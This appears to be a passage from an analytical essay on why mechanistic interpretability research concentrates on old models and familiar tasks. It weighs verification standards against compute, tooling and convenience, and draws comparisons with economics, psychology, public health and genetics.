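If the gap is 4 for the full network and 0 when everything is ablated, a circuit with a gap of 3 scores 0.75 and a circuit with a gap of 5 scores 1.25. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

Researchers disagree about whether a faithfulness score of 1.25 is better than 1, so MIB has two measures. Both are based on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size, using ten sizes from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. The first measure is the area under this curve, which is larger when a method finds components that help with the task. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when the method's circuits match the model's behavior, including its mistakes. Because both measures cover all ten sizes,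 nobody can improve a method's score by picking a convenient one.

This is a careful way to compare methods, but it requires right answers and matched prompts, so it excludes behaviours such as praising a bad poem.

Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks can lead people to keep improving scores on a narrow set of problems. They include some less familiar tasks, such as science questions from a 2018 collection that developers often use to test language models. As far as the team knows, nobody had previously used interventions to study how models answer these questions, which shows how separate circuit research had stayed from the rest of the field.

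The older tasks were still in use in October 2026, when Geng and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores sometimes favour the worse of two circuits. For their tests on ordinary language models, they chose the name task, the year comparison (also called Greater-Than), the acronym task, and Docstring, in which the model completes the documentation of a Python function. Other researchers had published a circuit for each of these between 2022 and 2024. Geng and colleagues could only use behaviours with published circuits, because they made their test cases by swapping components in and out of those circuits and used the circuits' sizes as a limit for the automated searches.

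MIB compares methods, Geng and colleagues tested a score, and the Mamba study tested whether tools transfer. All of them needed a known answer, as did the tests of AI agents on published circuits, and only a few behaviours have one. The old tasks may persist largely because researchers want to verify their methods. A researcher who wants to explain a new behaviour doesn't have that reason to return to them.

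The argument about strict standards should therefore treat standards for claims separately from standards for methods. Even if reviewers required less of a claim about sycophancy, people who develop search algorithms would still use the name task, because it has trusted answers. Stricter standards for methods could even increase its use, unless someone produces trusted answers for other behaviours.

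### Rival explanations

Limited access to models is the simplest alternative explanation. Mechanistic researchers need to read and change a model's activations, and Barez and colleagues point out that they often can't when a company offers the model only as a service. This explains why few outsiders study Claude's internals, but not why they choose GPT-2 small over Llama-3.1 8B, since anyone can download both.

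Limited computing power is a more plausible cause. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, tracing a behaviour to individual components takes an impractical amount of computation in models with more than 100 billion parameters, so most researchers settle for coarser analyses or approximations. Approximation saves a lot of time even on small models. Sawant and Krejčí report that a common search method, which patches connections one at a time to test them, takes about 8 minutes to process 50 examples of the name task on a single graphics processor. A newer method needs only one pass through the network and takes about 5 seconds. At these rates, surveying a hundred behaviours would take about 13 hours with the older method and 8 minutes with the newer one.

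The faster method also doesn't need matched prompts, so researchers can apply it to ordinary text. If computing power and prompt-writing were the main obstacles, researchers should already be using methods like this to study a wider range of behaviours.

But the fast method gives weaker evidence, because it never changes anything in the network to see what happens. If reviewers insist on patching, researchers have to do the slow experiments anyway, and the saving mostly disappears. An 8-billion-parameter model takes little compute to run once but a lot to run again for every connection in a proposed circuit, and researchers do that only because they, or their reviewers, want causal evidence. The high demand for compute is therefore partly a result of the standard of proof, so the two are not fully separate explanations for why researchers study small models.

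Software also affects which models researchers study. Many use TransformerLens, a free library originally developed by Neel Nanda, to record, remove or replace activations in models such as the GPT-2 family as they run. Ordinary machine-learning software is mostly for training models, so without such a library each team would have to build these tools itself. Once a library makes one family of models convenient to study, students will tend to start with that family.

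Calderon and Reichart provide some evidence that convenience shapes research even where proof is not the issue. Outside NLP, in fields such as medicine and social science, researchers often use LIME and SHAP, two packages that estimate which parts of an input influenced a model's output. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that didn't use a large language model, the packages accounted for 17.5 percent of interpretability work outside NLP and 6.3 percent within it. Calderon and Reichart think this is partly because the packages are popular, well documented and easy to apply, and partly because people outside NLP care less about what happens inside a model. They can't tell from their data how much each reason contributes.

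Teaching material probably has a similar effect, though none of these surveys measures it. Barez and colleagues published code notebooks with their survey so that readers can reproduce key findings. They also return to one case study, induction heads, in three chapters. This repetition helps people learn, but it also means that newcomers first practise on behaviours that someone has already explained.

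Rewards for novelty can keep old tasks in use. As the critics of lax standards point out, a new method is often enough to get a paper published, and an old task is the easiest place to show that a new method works. If novelty meant a new behaviour, these rewards should have the opposite effect, because a fifth paper on the name task would be harder to publish than the first paper on flattery.

The growth of self-explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that strict standards govern interpretability in general. Among NLP papers from 2023 and 2024, 30.8 percent of those that used a large language model had models explain themselves, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. Outside NLP, the figures were 48.7 and 6.2 percent. Many researchers adopted this method because new models had made it easy, even though it is weakly verified. There is good evidence that a model's stated reasons often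 don't match how it reached its answer, and Calderon and Reichart find the rapid adoption concerning. Strict standards may still help explain why circuit researchers keep studying the name task, but they did not prevent this shift elsewhere in the field.

### Lag where nobody asks for a circuit

Researchers who only test what models can do are a useful comparison because they have no mechanism to verify, so strict standards for verifying mechanisms can't explain why they keep using old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The most common design was to test an existing model on a practical task.

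They measured each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results and on which GPT-5 scores 150. They then compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

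These figures depend on test dates, which most papers don't report, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median paper tested a model that was already behind, though by only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may choose models more carefully, so the typical gap could be larger.

Some of these papers used a weaker model even though the same company had released a stronger one at around the same time, such as GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor say they don't know why researchers chose the models they did. Price or convenience looks like the reason, but they mention publication delays and lack of access as other possibilities.

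Academic research on AI lags behind the newest models even when it requires no proof about a model's internals. Some of the lag in interpretability surely has the same causes, so verification doesn't fully explain why circuit papers study older models.

The two lags differ greatly in size, however. Going by the two Claude models, a gap of 10 points is about a year of progress. Researchers who used GPT-2 small in October 2026 were working on a model from 2019, about seven years old. Ordinary delays and prices can't explain most of that lag. Many of these researchers also chose the old model deliberately. A paper that tests last year's chatbot on medical questions usually aims to tell doctors about current AI, so the chatbot's age is a flaw. Someone who uses GPT-2 small to check a search algorithm may not care how old the model is, because they need its published circuit.

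### Telling the causes apart

None of these studies isolates the effect of verification standards, because they describe what researchers publish under a given standard. Measuring the effect would require comparing research under different standards while other conditions stay roughly the same.

A natural experiment would arise if a conference began to require a stricter test for circuits, such as stable results on resampled data. If strict standards narrow research, the share of its circuit papers that deal with diffuse behaviours should then fall. Steering papers at the same conference would make a good comparison group, because new models and research fashions would affect both groups but the rule would apply only to circuit papers. The multitask model suggests that a shift away from diffuse work depends on whether the rule makes it proportionally harder than crisp work, so a fall in the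 total number of circuit papers would not be enough evidence.

Such a study would need a lot of papers. ACL and EMNLP published 160 interpretability papers in 2023, and if about 12 percent were mechanistic, as in Calderon and Reichart's sample, that is roughly 19. If a new rule cut the share of mechanistic papers on diffuse behaviours from 40 to 20 percent, a comparison of 19 papers from the year before with 19 from the year after would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. With three years of papers on each side, the standard error would fall to about 9 points and the drop would probably be detectable. But much else changes over six years. Calderon and Reichart found that the mix of methods in NLP was fairly stable for most of a decade, until large language models changed it within two years. The field has grown since 2023, so a study that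 included the machine-learning conferences might now find enough papers in a shorter period.

Another approach is to compare the topics of peer-reviewed work with those of work that wasn't peer reviewed. The survey by Barez and colleagues could help, since its colour-coded citations separate formally published work from preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. The survey doesn't compare the two groups' topics, but someone could do so by sorting its references.

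The list from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues already allows a rough version of this, because it names the place of publication for each study:

| Where the study appeared | Studies | On safety and reliability | Searched for a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, journal or workshop | 174 | 23 (13%) | 10 (6%) |
| Preprint or blog post only | 59 | 12 (20%) | 2 (3%) |

As critics of strict standards would predict, studies without peer review were more often about safety and less often about circuits. But the gap of 7 percentage points on safety is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the figure for circuits without peer review is based on two papers. Many preprints are also papers that no conference has accepted yet. They tend to be more recent, so the gap on safety may exist because the topic has become more popular.

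Even a much larger comparison would be confounded by unequal access to models. The unreviewed group includes Anthropic's report on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which outsiders could not have written under any standard of proof because they didn't have the model. If company blogs cover larger models and more worrying behaviours than conference papers do, the most likely reason is that companies have access to those models. A fair comparison would involve people with the same access, such as independent researchers who all use downloadable models, some of whom write for conferences and some only for LessWrong. It would also need to account for the possibility that people who dislike formal requirements might already have different research interests.

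Peer review is an imperfect measure of strictness. Researchers who hope to submit a preprint to a conference choose its topic with reviewers in mind, and LessWrong readers can also be demanding, as the name-mover team found.

The other explanations are easier to test because their causes change at known times. When TransformerLens adds support for a new model, researchers can check whether circuit papers on that model follow. When someone publishes a trusted circuit for a new behaviour, researchers can count how many method papers adopt it. They could also offer a random half of the applicants to a research programme free computing time on larger models and see whether they choose different behaviours or repeat the name task on a bigger network. If most repeat it, computing costs were not the reason they stayed with it, and the need for a known answer would become a much more likely explanation.

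## Economics, psychology and public health after standards rose

Interpretability does not yet have a before-and-after comparison of stricter standards, but researchers in other fields have worked under such standards for years. Economists began to require better evidence about causes, psychology journals began to require larger samples, and reviewers of public health research began to require randomised trials. In all three fields, critics complained that researchers were neglecting important questions as a result. Psychology offers the best test of that complaint because its journals changed their rules at known times, and one changed later than the others.

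### Economics: showing what caused what

Suppose a government wants to know whether a training course raises people's earnings. People who took the course earn £24,000 a year on average, and people who didn't earn £21,000. The course may deserve little credit for this, because ambitious people may be more likely to sign up. In general,

difference in earnings = effect of the course + selection bias

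where selection bias is the gap that would have separated the two groups if nobody had taken the course. If the people who signed up would have earned £23,000 anyway, the course added £1,000 and the other £2,000 is selection bias.

Economists say they have identified a causal effect when they can separate these two parts. The surest way is to hand out places by lottery, so that the people who get one differ from the rest only by chance. Where economists can't run a lottery, they look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some people and not others. If region A introduces the course and region B doesn't, they can compare how earnings changed in each:

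effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

If average earnings rise from £20,000 to £23,000 in region A and from £21,000 to £23,000 in region B, the estimated effect of the course is the difference between the two increases, £1,000. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that without the course, earnings would have risen by the same amount in both regions, so a sceptical reviewer will ask whether earnings in A were already growing faster and whether anything else changed there at the same time.

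Reasoning like this has spread widely enough for economists to speak of a "credibility revolution." In *Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics*, Currie, Kleven and Zwiers (2020) describe a long trend toward demanding more credibility and transparency from applied economists, and expect it to continue. They searched for terms related to methods in National Bureau of Economic Research working papers from 1980 to mid-2018 and in the top journals from 2004 to 2019. They also tracked mentions of threats to causal claims, such as selection and reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. Computing power and the supply of data grew enormously over the same years, so reviewers' demands were not the only reason for the change.

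The economist George Akerlof, a Nobel laureate, argued in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that economics rewards "hard" research over "soft" research, and that economists therefore ignore important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. On the usual scale, physics is at the hard end and history at the soft end. According to Central Banking's *Akerlof warns economics is biased against methods seen as ‘soft’*, he added that economists regard quantitative methods as harder than qualitative ones, and causal identification as particularly hard. In the slides for an earlier talk, *Sins of Omission* (2017), he called this a "multi-tasking problem", the same problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled with the teacher's bonus. He wants journals and promotion committees to be much more tolerant of other methods.

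Akerlof's complaint covers more than standards of evidence, however. In his slides, he describes economists' notion of scientific method as simple models plus statistical analysis. A mathematical model without data counts as hard, although it verifies nothing about the world. Economists who strongly prefer precision might avoid soft topics even if nobody asked them to identify a cause, so some of the neglect he describes could have arisen without the credibility revolution.

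Defenders of the new methods can also argue that fewer studies of a topic don't always mean less knowledge about it. Suppose ten studies have compared rich and poor countries to test whether a policy causes growth, and all ten suffer from the same selection bias. An eleventh would make readers more confident but teach them hardly anything, so economics loses little if a stricter standard prevents it. Small, reliable answers can also add up. Economists can't learn much about training courses in general from one region, but twenty estimates from regions with different industries and courses start to show when training works. This argument is weaker for events that are rare or affect every country at once, such as a global financial crisis, because economists can't collect twenty clean comparisons.

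Counting how many papers use the new methods can't settle this dispute, since a field could adopt new methods and keep all its old questions. Counting papers by topic can hide differences between questions. A subject index would file under unemployment both a paper on why unemployment rises in recessions and a paper on whether a reminder letter gets people to job interviews. A useful count would classify papers by research question and compare branches of economics that adopted the new standards at different times. Without such evidence, Akerlof's charge is a plausible argument about incentives, much like the argument that strict tests keep researchers on the name task.

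### Psychology: larger samples and more questionnaires

In 2011, psychologists began a long debate about how many of their published findings were false. Around the same time, the social psychologist Diederik Stapel turned out to have committed fraud. Reformers called for more replications and for researchers to register their plans before collecting data. Between 2012 and 2015, leading social psychology journals also adopted guidelines on statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect.

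Researchers usually raise statistical power by recruiting more people. A study with 120 participants split into two equal groups has about a 59 percent chance of detecting a moderate effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent threshold. With 195 participants, the chance is about 80 percent.

Those are the average sample sizes that Kai Sassenberg and Lara Ditrich found in social psychology in 2011 and 2018. They suspected that researchers would get larger samples by switching to methods that took fewer resources. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Psychology Research Today Has More Participants, Online Studies, Self-Report Measures*, their 2019 paper covered 1,300 studies from 466 articles in four journals. They used studies from 2009, 2011, 2016 and 2018 in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* (PSPB) and the *Journal of Experimental Social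 Psychology* (JESP), but only from 2011 and 2016 in *Social Psychology and Personality Science* (SPPS) and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* (JPSP). The assistants who classified the studies did not know what the pair expected to find.

| Year | Journals covered | Average participants per study | Entirely online | Self-report only | Studies per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
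| 2009 | JESP, PSPB | 117 | 6.0% | 46.1% | 2.2 |
| 2011 | All four | 120 | 11.4% | 38.8% | 2.6 |
| 2016 | All four | 179 | 43.9% | 58.5% | 3.2 |
| 2018 | JESP, PSPB | 195 | 49.8% | 68.0% | 3.5 |

(The averages count any sample above 500 as 500, so that a few enormous studies don't dominate.)

A study counts as self-report only if participants described their own thoughts, feelings or actions and the researchers measured nothing else, such as behaviour, memory, reaction times or heart rate. Such studies made up 39 percent of the total in 2011 and 68 percent in 2018. Researchers also put more studies in each article, although putting in fewer would have made larger samples easier to recruit. Multiplying the average sample size by the average number of studies per article gives roughly 300 participants per article in 2011 and 680 in 2018.

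Journals asked for larger samples whatever the method, but the demand favoured questionnaires, probably because their workload grows little with the number of participants. Suppose designing and writing up any study takes 80 hours, observing behaviour adds an hour per participant, and an online questionnaire adds almost no time per participant. With 50 participants, the behavioural study takes 130 hours and the questionnaire about 80, so the behavioural study takes 1.6 times as long. With 200 participants, it takes 280 hours, or 3.5 times as long as the questionnaire. Applying the same rule to every method can therefore make one kind of research proportionally much harder than another, which is the condition for a stricter standard to change what people study.

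Measuring behaviour has other disadvantages when samples must be large. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, points out that an observed behaviour is often a single yes or no, such as whether a passer-by returns a lost item. A yes or no carries less information than a graded answer. If it splits people evenly and the underlying tendency follows a bell curve, researchers need about 57 percent more participants than with a graded answer to detect the same small effect. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, as when observers must decide whether a gesture was friendly. Ethics boards may also approve a survey more readily.

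#### Whether the new rules caused the change

Studies with larger samples were more likely to be online (a correlation of 0.36) and to use only self-report (0.22), as one would expect if researchers were economising. But cheap online samples became available during the same years. In 1982, articles in JPSP relied heavily on laboratory experiments with college students, and by 2016 online participant pools had replaced them. Researchers who can reach hundreds of people in an afternoon might do so even if no editor asks for a larger sample.

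JESP helps to separate these causes because it did not explicitly stress power in its editorial guidelines until 2016, too late to affect the articles it published that year. Between 2011 and 2016, the share of self-report studies rose in the other three journals but did not change in JESP. By 2018, JESP looked much more like the others. This is a rough difference in differences, with JESP as region B, and it suggests that the guidelines pushed researchers toward self-report.

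The comparison has weaknesses. Sassenberg and Ditrich collected 2018 data for only one other journal, PSPB. They also added the extra years for JESP because it had changed least, and a journal chosen for an unusually small change will tend to look more typical when measured again. PSPB also fits the proposed explanation imperfectly, because its use of self-report rose even though its samples grew less than those in JPSP and SPPS. Sassenberg and Ditrich mention another possible cause, that failed replications had made psychologists distrust behavioural measures.

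The share of online studies rose fastest in JPSP, and the other journals, including JESP, did not differ reliably from one another. Researchers therefore seem to have moved online largely because they could, whereas the move to self-report followed the change in editorial rules more closely.

Most of psychology's decline in observing behaviour came before the reforms, which also limits what they can explain. Baumeister, Vohs and Funder (2007), in *Psychology as the Science of Self-Reports and Finger Movements*, complained that psychologists were giving up direct observation of behaviour several years before any journal changed its rules on statistical power. According to a later commentary, *The Unbearable Lightness of Finger Movements*, they found that the share of JPSP studies that observed behaviour had fallen from about 80 percent to about 15 percent in 30 years. Doliński (2018), in *Is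 Psychology Still a Science of Behaviour?*, repeated the count on a later volume and found 6 percent. These counts are stricter than Sassenberg and Ditrich's, because pressing a key in a reaction-time test is hardly social behaviour, even though it is not self-report.

Some psychologists doubt that anything valuable was lost. *The Task of Social Psychology Is to Explain Behavior* (2018) questions whether observation declined and whether a science of behaviour needs it, because researchers can infer behaviour from its outcomes and other traces. It also notes that the supposed golden age of observation included a crisis, when a 1969 review showed that people's stated attitudes often had little to do with how they acted. But that history could also be a reason to keep observing people, because if stated attitudes predict behaviour badly, a field that mostly collects them needs some way to find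 out when they mislead.

#### What the reforms gained

Larger samples reduce the share of false findings, but only modestly. Suppose one in ten of the ideas psychologists test is true, and that they report every test without selection. With a sample of 120 and the moderate effect above, about 43 percent of significant results would be false. With a sample of 195, about 36 percent would be. The share falls so little because a larger sample doesn't lower the 5 percent chance that each false idea passes the test. Selective reporting would raise both figures, so registering plans in advance could help more than recruiting more people.

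Direct evidence of improvement is thin. *Did social psychologists change their research practice* (Replication Index, 2019), a case study, estimated the share of all tests, published or not, that had produced significant results. The estimate was 26 percent before 2012 (uncertainty range 9 to 36 percent) and 40 percent afterward (18 to 59 percent). An increase would mean stronger studies, but the ranges overlap, so there may have been no change. About 70 percent of published tests were significant in both periods, far above either estimate, so researchers were apparently still not publishing many of their nonsignificant results.

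*The state of social and personality science* surveyed 1,166 psychologists and found more pessimism than optimism about the field. It also compared articles from 2003 and 2004 with articles from 2013 and 2014, which was early to look for effects of rules that journals adopted between 2012 and 2015. Replication Index reported in 2026 that 37 percent of a set of psychology findings had replicated, compared with 51 percent in other social sciences. The psychology rate is poor, but these figures don't compare findings from before and after the reforms.

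There is therefore fairly good evidence that psychologists changed their methods, and weaker evidence that their results became more reliable. The reforms may well have been worthwhile, since the expected gain in statistical power is real. But looking only at sample sizes would miss what researchers gave up to reach them.

### Public health and the inverse evidence law

Medical researchers usually prove that a treatment works with a randomised trial, in which they give the treatment to randomly chosen participants and compare them with the rest. By the early 2000s, many reviews of health research included only these trials. That restriction suits new drugs, but a government can't easily assign a tax, a railway station or a lower speed limit at random.

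Ogilvie, Egan and colleagues (2005), in *Systematic reviews of health effects of social interventions*, examined how including only randomised trials would have changed their own review of ways to get people to walk or cycle instead of driving. Of the 69 relevant studies they had found, three were randomised trials. Those three were well written, easy to assess, and the only ones with robust data on health itself, but they covered only programmes aimed at individual commuters and coordinators who helped schools plan travel. A review of the trials alone would have left out publicity campaigns, cycle routes, new transport services and charges for drivers.

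Ogilvie and colleagues concluded that researchers know least about the measures most likely to influence whole populations, a pattern that earlier writers on public health had named the "inverse evidence law". This could happen because such measures work less well or because researchers evaluate them less rigorously. In their review, the best evidence of success came from programmes for motivated volunteers, and they thought this reflected, at least in part, which schemes researchers had tested well.

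Small effects contribute to the pattern because they require much larger trials to detect, even when they add up to a larger benefit. Suppose a course persuades 1,000 volunteers to walk an extra 60 minutes a week each, and a redesign of a city's streets adds 2 minutes a week for each of 100,000 residents. The redesign produces more than three times as much extra walking (200,000 minutes against 60,000). If people's weekly walking varies with a standard deviation of 120 minutes, a trial with the usual 80 percent power needs about 64 people per group to detect the course's effect and about 57,600 to detect the redesign's. The redesign is even harder to test than these figures suggest, because planners redesign a whole city at once, so a proper trial would need many cities.

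Ogilvie and colleagues graded each study on two scales, its design and the people it described, instead of using a single ranking. A well-designed study may produce an accurate count of cars on a road, but that count can't show whether drivers who stopped using the road now walk, take the bus or drive another way. They excluded 29 studies that neither followed people forward in time nor had a comparison group, nine that didn't describe local residents or a suitable part of the local population, and another nine that gave too little information, which left 22.

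They then went back to the excluded studies. Including them did not change the main conclusions, which supports the case for strict rules. But the weak studies were still useful. They covered measures that the better studies didn't, including parking charges and organised health walks. They also included case studies of 13 cities with ambitious transport policies, several of them famous as successes. Even this weak evidence was enough to show that the popular success stories were poorly supported. Only three of the 13 cities recorded any favourable shift, and in two of those it appeared in trips to the city centre but not in residents' travel overall.

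#### Standards as one cause among several

Researchers may leave policies untested for reasons unrelated to reviewers. *Using natural experimental studies to guide public health action* (Ogilvie, Adams and colleagues, 2019) describes political, practical and cultural obstacles. The political ones arise because researchers can't study a tax that no government introduces, and governments often start new schemes too quickly for anyone to collect data beforehand. The practical ones arise because natural experiments are complicated and unpredictable. The cultural ones arise because researchers find it easier to get grants, papers and promotions from trials of programmes for individuals, or from studies that observe who gets ill, than from evaluations of policy.

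Only the cultural obstacle fits the claim that strict standards steer research, and it fits imperfectly. Studies that observe who gets ill are among the safe career choices, even though their design is weak for showing what a policy would do. They should not be safe if strictness alone determined careers, so familiarity and speed seem to matter too.

*How policy informs the evidence* gives an example of how studying individuals can mislead. Researchers can identify personal traits that raise the risk of unemployment. But the overall unemployment rate has differed 14-fold between periods with different government tax and spending policies, and nobody expects many trials of such policies. Traits may explain who loses a job in a given year without explaining why so many more people lose one in another year. White and Adams (2018), in *Different scientific approaches are needed to generate stronger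 evidence*, add that measures which ask little of individuals, such as tobacco taxes, are likely to be the most effective and the fairest, so good evidence is scarcest for the measures where it might be most valuable.

#### How reviewers changed the grading

Public health researchers responded by changing what counts as adequate evidence for different decisions. Ogilvie and colleagues (2019) compare a conventional trial to a traffic light, which governments use to decide whether to go ahead with a policy. They want evaluations of existing policies to work more like a compass, which governments can use to correct their course after they have started.

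Their example is the British levy on sugary drinks. The government announced it in 2016, based on studies linking these drinks to disease, simulations, and limited experience with similar taxes elsewhere. The levy applied to the whole country at once, so researchers couldn't randomise. They planned to use interrupted time series, in which they project the trend from before a policy and measure how far later figures depart from it. Because something else might have changed at the same moment, they also planned to examine several outcomes, since a coincidence could explain one change more easily than all of them. If the levy works, manufacturers should cut the sugar in their drinks, prices should move as expected, and people should buy more low-sugar alternatives.

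Other reviewers adapted their grading criteria. GRADE, one of the rating systems reviewed in *Rating the quality of a body of evidence* (Movsisyan, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), traditionally starts evidence from randomised trials at a high rating and evidence from other designs at a low one. *Promotion, prevention and protection*, a review of mental health measures in poorer countries, instead gave the label "best practice" to policies with good natural experiments and evidence of value for money. *Population-level interventions for the primary prevention of dementia* wrote its own criteria for high and moderate confidence, and acknowledged that applying them involved some subjective judgement.

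A new label does not strengthen the evidence. Ogilvie and colleagues themselves cite a review of changes to streets and buildings in which studies with weaker designs were more likely to report benefits. A reader who sees "best practice" may think the evidence is as strong as a trial's, so reviewers should say separately how certain they are about an effect and whether that certainty is enough to act on.

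*Evidence-Based Public Health* gives a reason for acting on weaker evidence in public health than in medicine. Doctors usually assume they should change nothing until a treatment is shown to work, while public health officials often assume that changing nothing will cause harm. Its example is Australian policy on smoking among Indigenous people, where officials relied mostly on expert opinion and weaker studies because trials were difficult and delay might have widened a health gap. *Evidence for objects of implementation in healthcare*, a policy statement from two journals, limits this flexibility. The journals accept a population measure without a randomised trial if the studies offer as much certainty as circumstances allow, the measure is feasible and acceptable, and it has little potential for harm.

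### How closely interpretability resembles them

A researcher studying GPT-2 small can run the Mary sentence with and without a given head, keep everything else identical, and repeat the experiment on thousands of sentences in a morning, whereas an economist can't rerun the same year with and without a tax. Because the researcher decides which runs get the intervention, selection bias like that in the training course example hardly arises. Economists may have to abandon a question because no natural experiment occurs, but interpretability researchers with access to a model can always intervene on something. They run into difficulty when interpreting the result, for example when a backup head hides the effect of an ablation.

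Akerlof's complaint applies better to interpretability if it is read as a complaint about taste, like Olah and Jermyn's objection to precise numbers that may not measure anything important. Researchers can publish such numbers even in a field with perfect experiments.

Psychology is a closer match, and it suggests looking for changes in how a topic is studied, which a count of topics would miss. Social psychologists could keep studying helpfulness or prejudice but replace an hour of observation with a questionnaire. Interpretability researchers can likewise keep studying sycophancy but replace open-ended flattery with factual questions that have right answers, as several recent studies did. A count of topics would show more work on a diffuse behaviour, even though part of the increase came from researchers finding a version of it that was easy to score.

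As in psychology, some observations also take more effort to collect than others. A program can write another 10,000 name sentences with almost no effort, but someone has to judge each extra reply about a poem. Requiring more data would therefore raise the relative effort of studying flattery, just as requiring more participants did for studying behaviour. An automated judge would save that effort, but researchers would have to check it against people's judgements, as psychologists should check self-reports against what people do.

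Interpretability shares public health's problem of many small effects, but few of its political and practical obstacles. Researchers can steer a model without legislation, and Anthropic could compare its steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with random directions at the same strength. Claims about network-wide changes can therefore meet a standard of causal evidence that claims about a national tax usually can't, which weakens the case for relaxing causal tests in interpretability compared with public health. There is a stronger case for a second scale, because a circuit study could get a high grade for its interventions and a low one for how closely its task resembles the behaviour people worry about.

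Whether weaker evidence is enough to act on also depends on the decision. If steering or an extra instruction might reduce flattery and does little harm when it fails, a developer can reasonably try it on modest evidence and watch the results. But people may give a model more freedom if they believe it has no hidden goals, so the two journals' condition about potential harm would rule out a lower standard for that claim.

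## Research that follows available data and tools

Social psychologists seem to have moved their studies online largely because it had become easy. Researchers in genetics and in the study of climate and war have also concentrated on a few convenient subjects, and nobody has traced this to a higher standard of proof. If convenience can produce this pattern without stricter standards, then finding it in interpretability doesn't show that strict verification standards caused it.

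### Genes and proteins

Human cells can make more than 20,000 proteins, and the first draft of the human genome, finished around 2000, gave biologists a list of most of the genes that encode them. But according to the news service BioWorld, the biochemist Aled Edwards and his colleagues reported in Nature in 2011 that more than 75 percent of research on human proteins still concerned the 10 percent that biologists had known about before 2000. *Q&A*, Akst's interview with Edwards in The Scientist, puts this favoured group at about 2,000 proteins, most of them enzymes.

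In a more detailed companion paper, *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader, Edwards and colleagues (2011) searched a database of biomedical papers for each of the 518 human kinases, which are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. The 50 most popular kinases accounted for 84 percent of the results up to 2002, when biologists published the full list of kinases. That share fell to 77 percent from 2003 to 2008 and 74 percent in 2009. The 300 least popular accounted for only 5 percent in 2009, even though experiments had shown that most of the kinases essential to cells were still relatively unexplored.

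The neglected proteins might matter less. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tested how well they could predict the number of papers on a gene from facts that don't directly describe its role in disease. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features for 12,948 human genes, and trained a program on 90 percent of the genes to predict the number of papers on each of the others. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match.

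| Information used | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The 430 features | 0.64 |
| Features and the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| Features and the year of the first papers on related genes in other species | 0.81 |
| Features and the number of papers on those related genes | 0.87 |

Just 15 of the features predicted almost as well as all 430. They include the gene's length and the amount of its protein that cells make. Biologists had long suspected that these affected how easy a gene was to study with older methods. An early start also had lasting effects. The 16 percent of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

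These correlations reflect importance as well as convenience, because some of the 15 features, such as how badly mutations in the gene affect people, are signs of importance. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times more likely than others to show such signs. But they got about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes, so importance explains only part of the gap.

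Funding decisions give clearer evidence. The same approach predicted spending on each gene by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 facts about links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those facts alone gave 0.43. The relationship between a gene's known disease links and its funding is surprisingly weak for an agency whose purpose is to improve health.

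None of these studies measured whether journals had become stricter, but Edwards thought reviewers were partly to blame. He told The Scientist that they would "probably ask for a lot more work" from someone who studied an unknown protein. Isserlin and colleagues add that this makes such proteins risky for anyone facing a grant renewal, a thesis deadline or a tenure decision. So even a fixed standard can favour familiar subjects, because it takes less work to meet when other people have already made the tools.

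### What moved attention

Nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules, are a good test of how much tools matter. Biologists discovered about 30 of them at around the same time in the mid-1990s. Nobody knew what these 30 did, but all of them looked like possible drug targets, so companies tried to make a chemical probe, a molecule that activates or blocks one particular protein, for every receptor. They succeeded with some of them.

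By 2009, each of the 19 most-studied receptors had a high-quality probe that anyone could buy, but only two of the other 29 did. Many of the neglected receptors had probes too, but these worked poorly in cells or weren't for sale. Research on a receptor also tended to increase after its probe came out. Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate causation from correlation, and probes may have been easier to make for receptors that were easier to study in other ways. But a general rise in standards would have affected all 48 receptors, so it can't explain why some became popular and others didn't.

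*The era of high-quality chemical probes* estimates that developing a chemical probe costs more than $2 million, and that researchers have adequate probes for only 795 human proteins. At that price, developing one for each of the other 18,000 or more proteins would cost over $36 billion.

Discoveries about disease also redirected research. Three kinases that few people had studied in 2002 became popular after geneticists linked them to cancer or Parkinson's disease. Large datasets have redirected research less reliably. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, genome-wide experiments often identify little-studied genes, but researchers drop them when they summarise and write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that early in the pandemic, genes that genome-wide data had identified as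 relevant to the disease likewise received little attention unless researchers had already studied them for other reasons.

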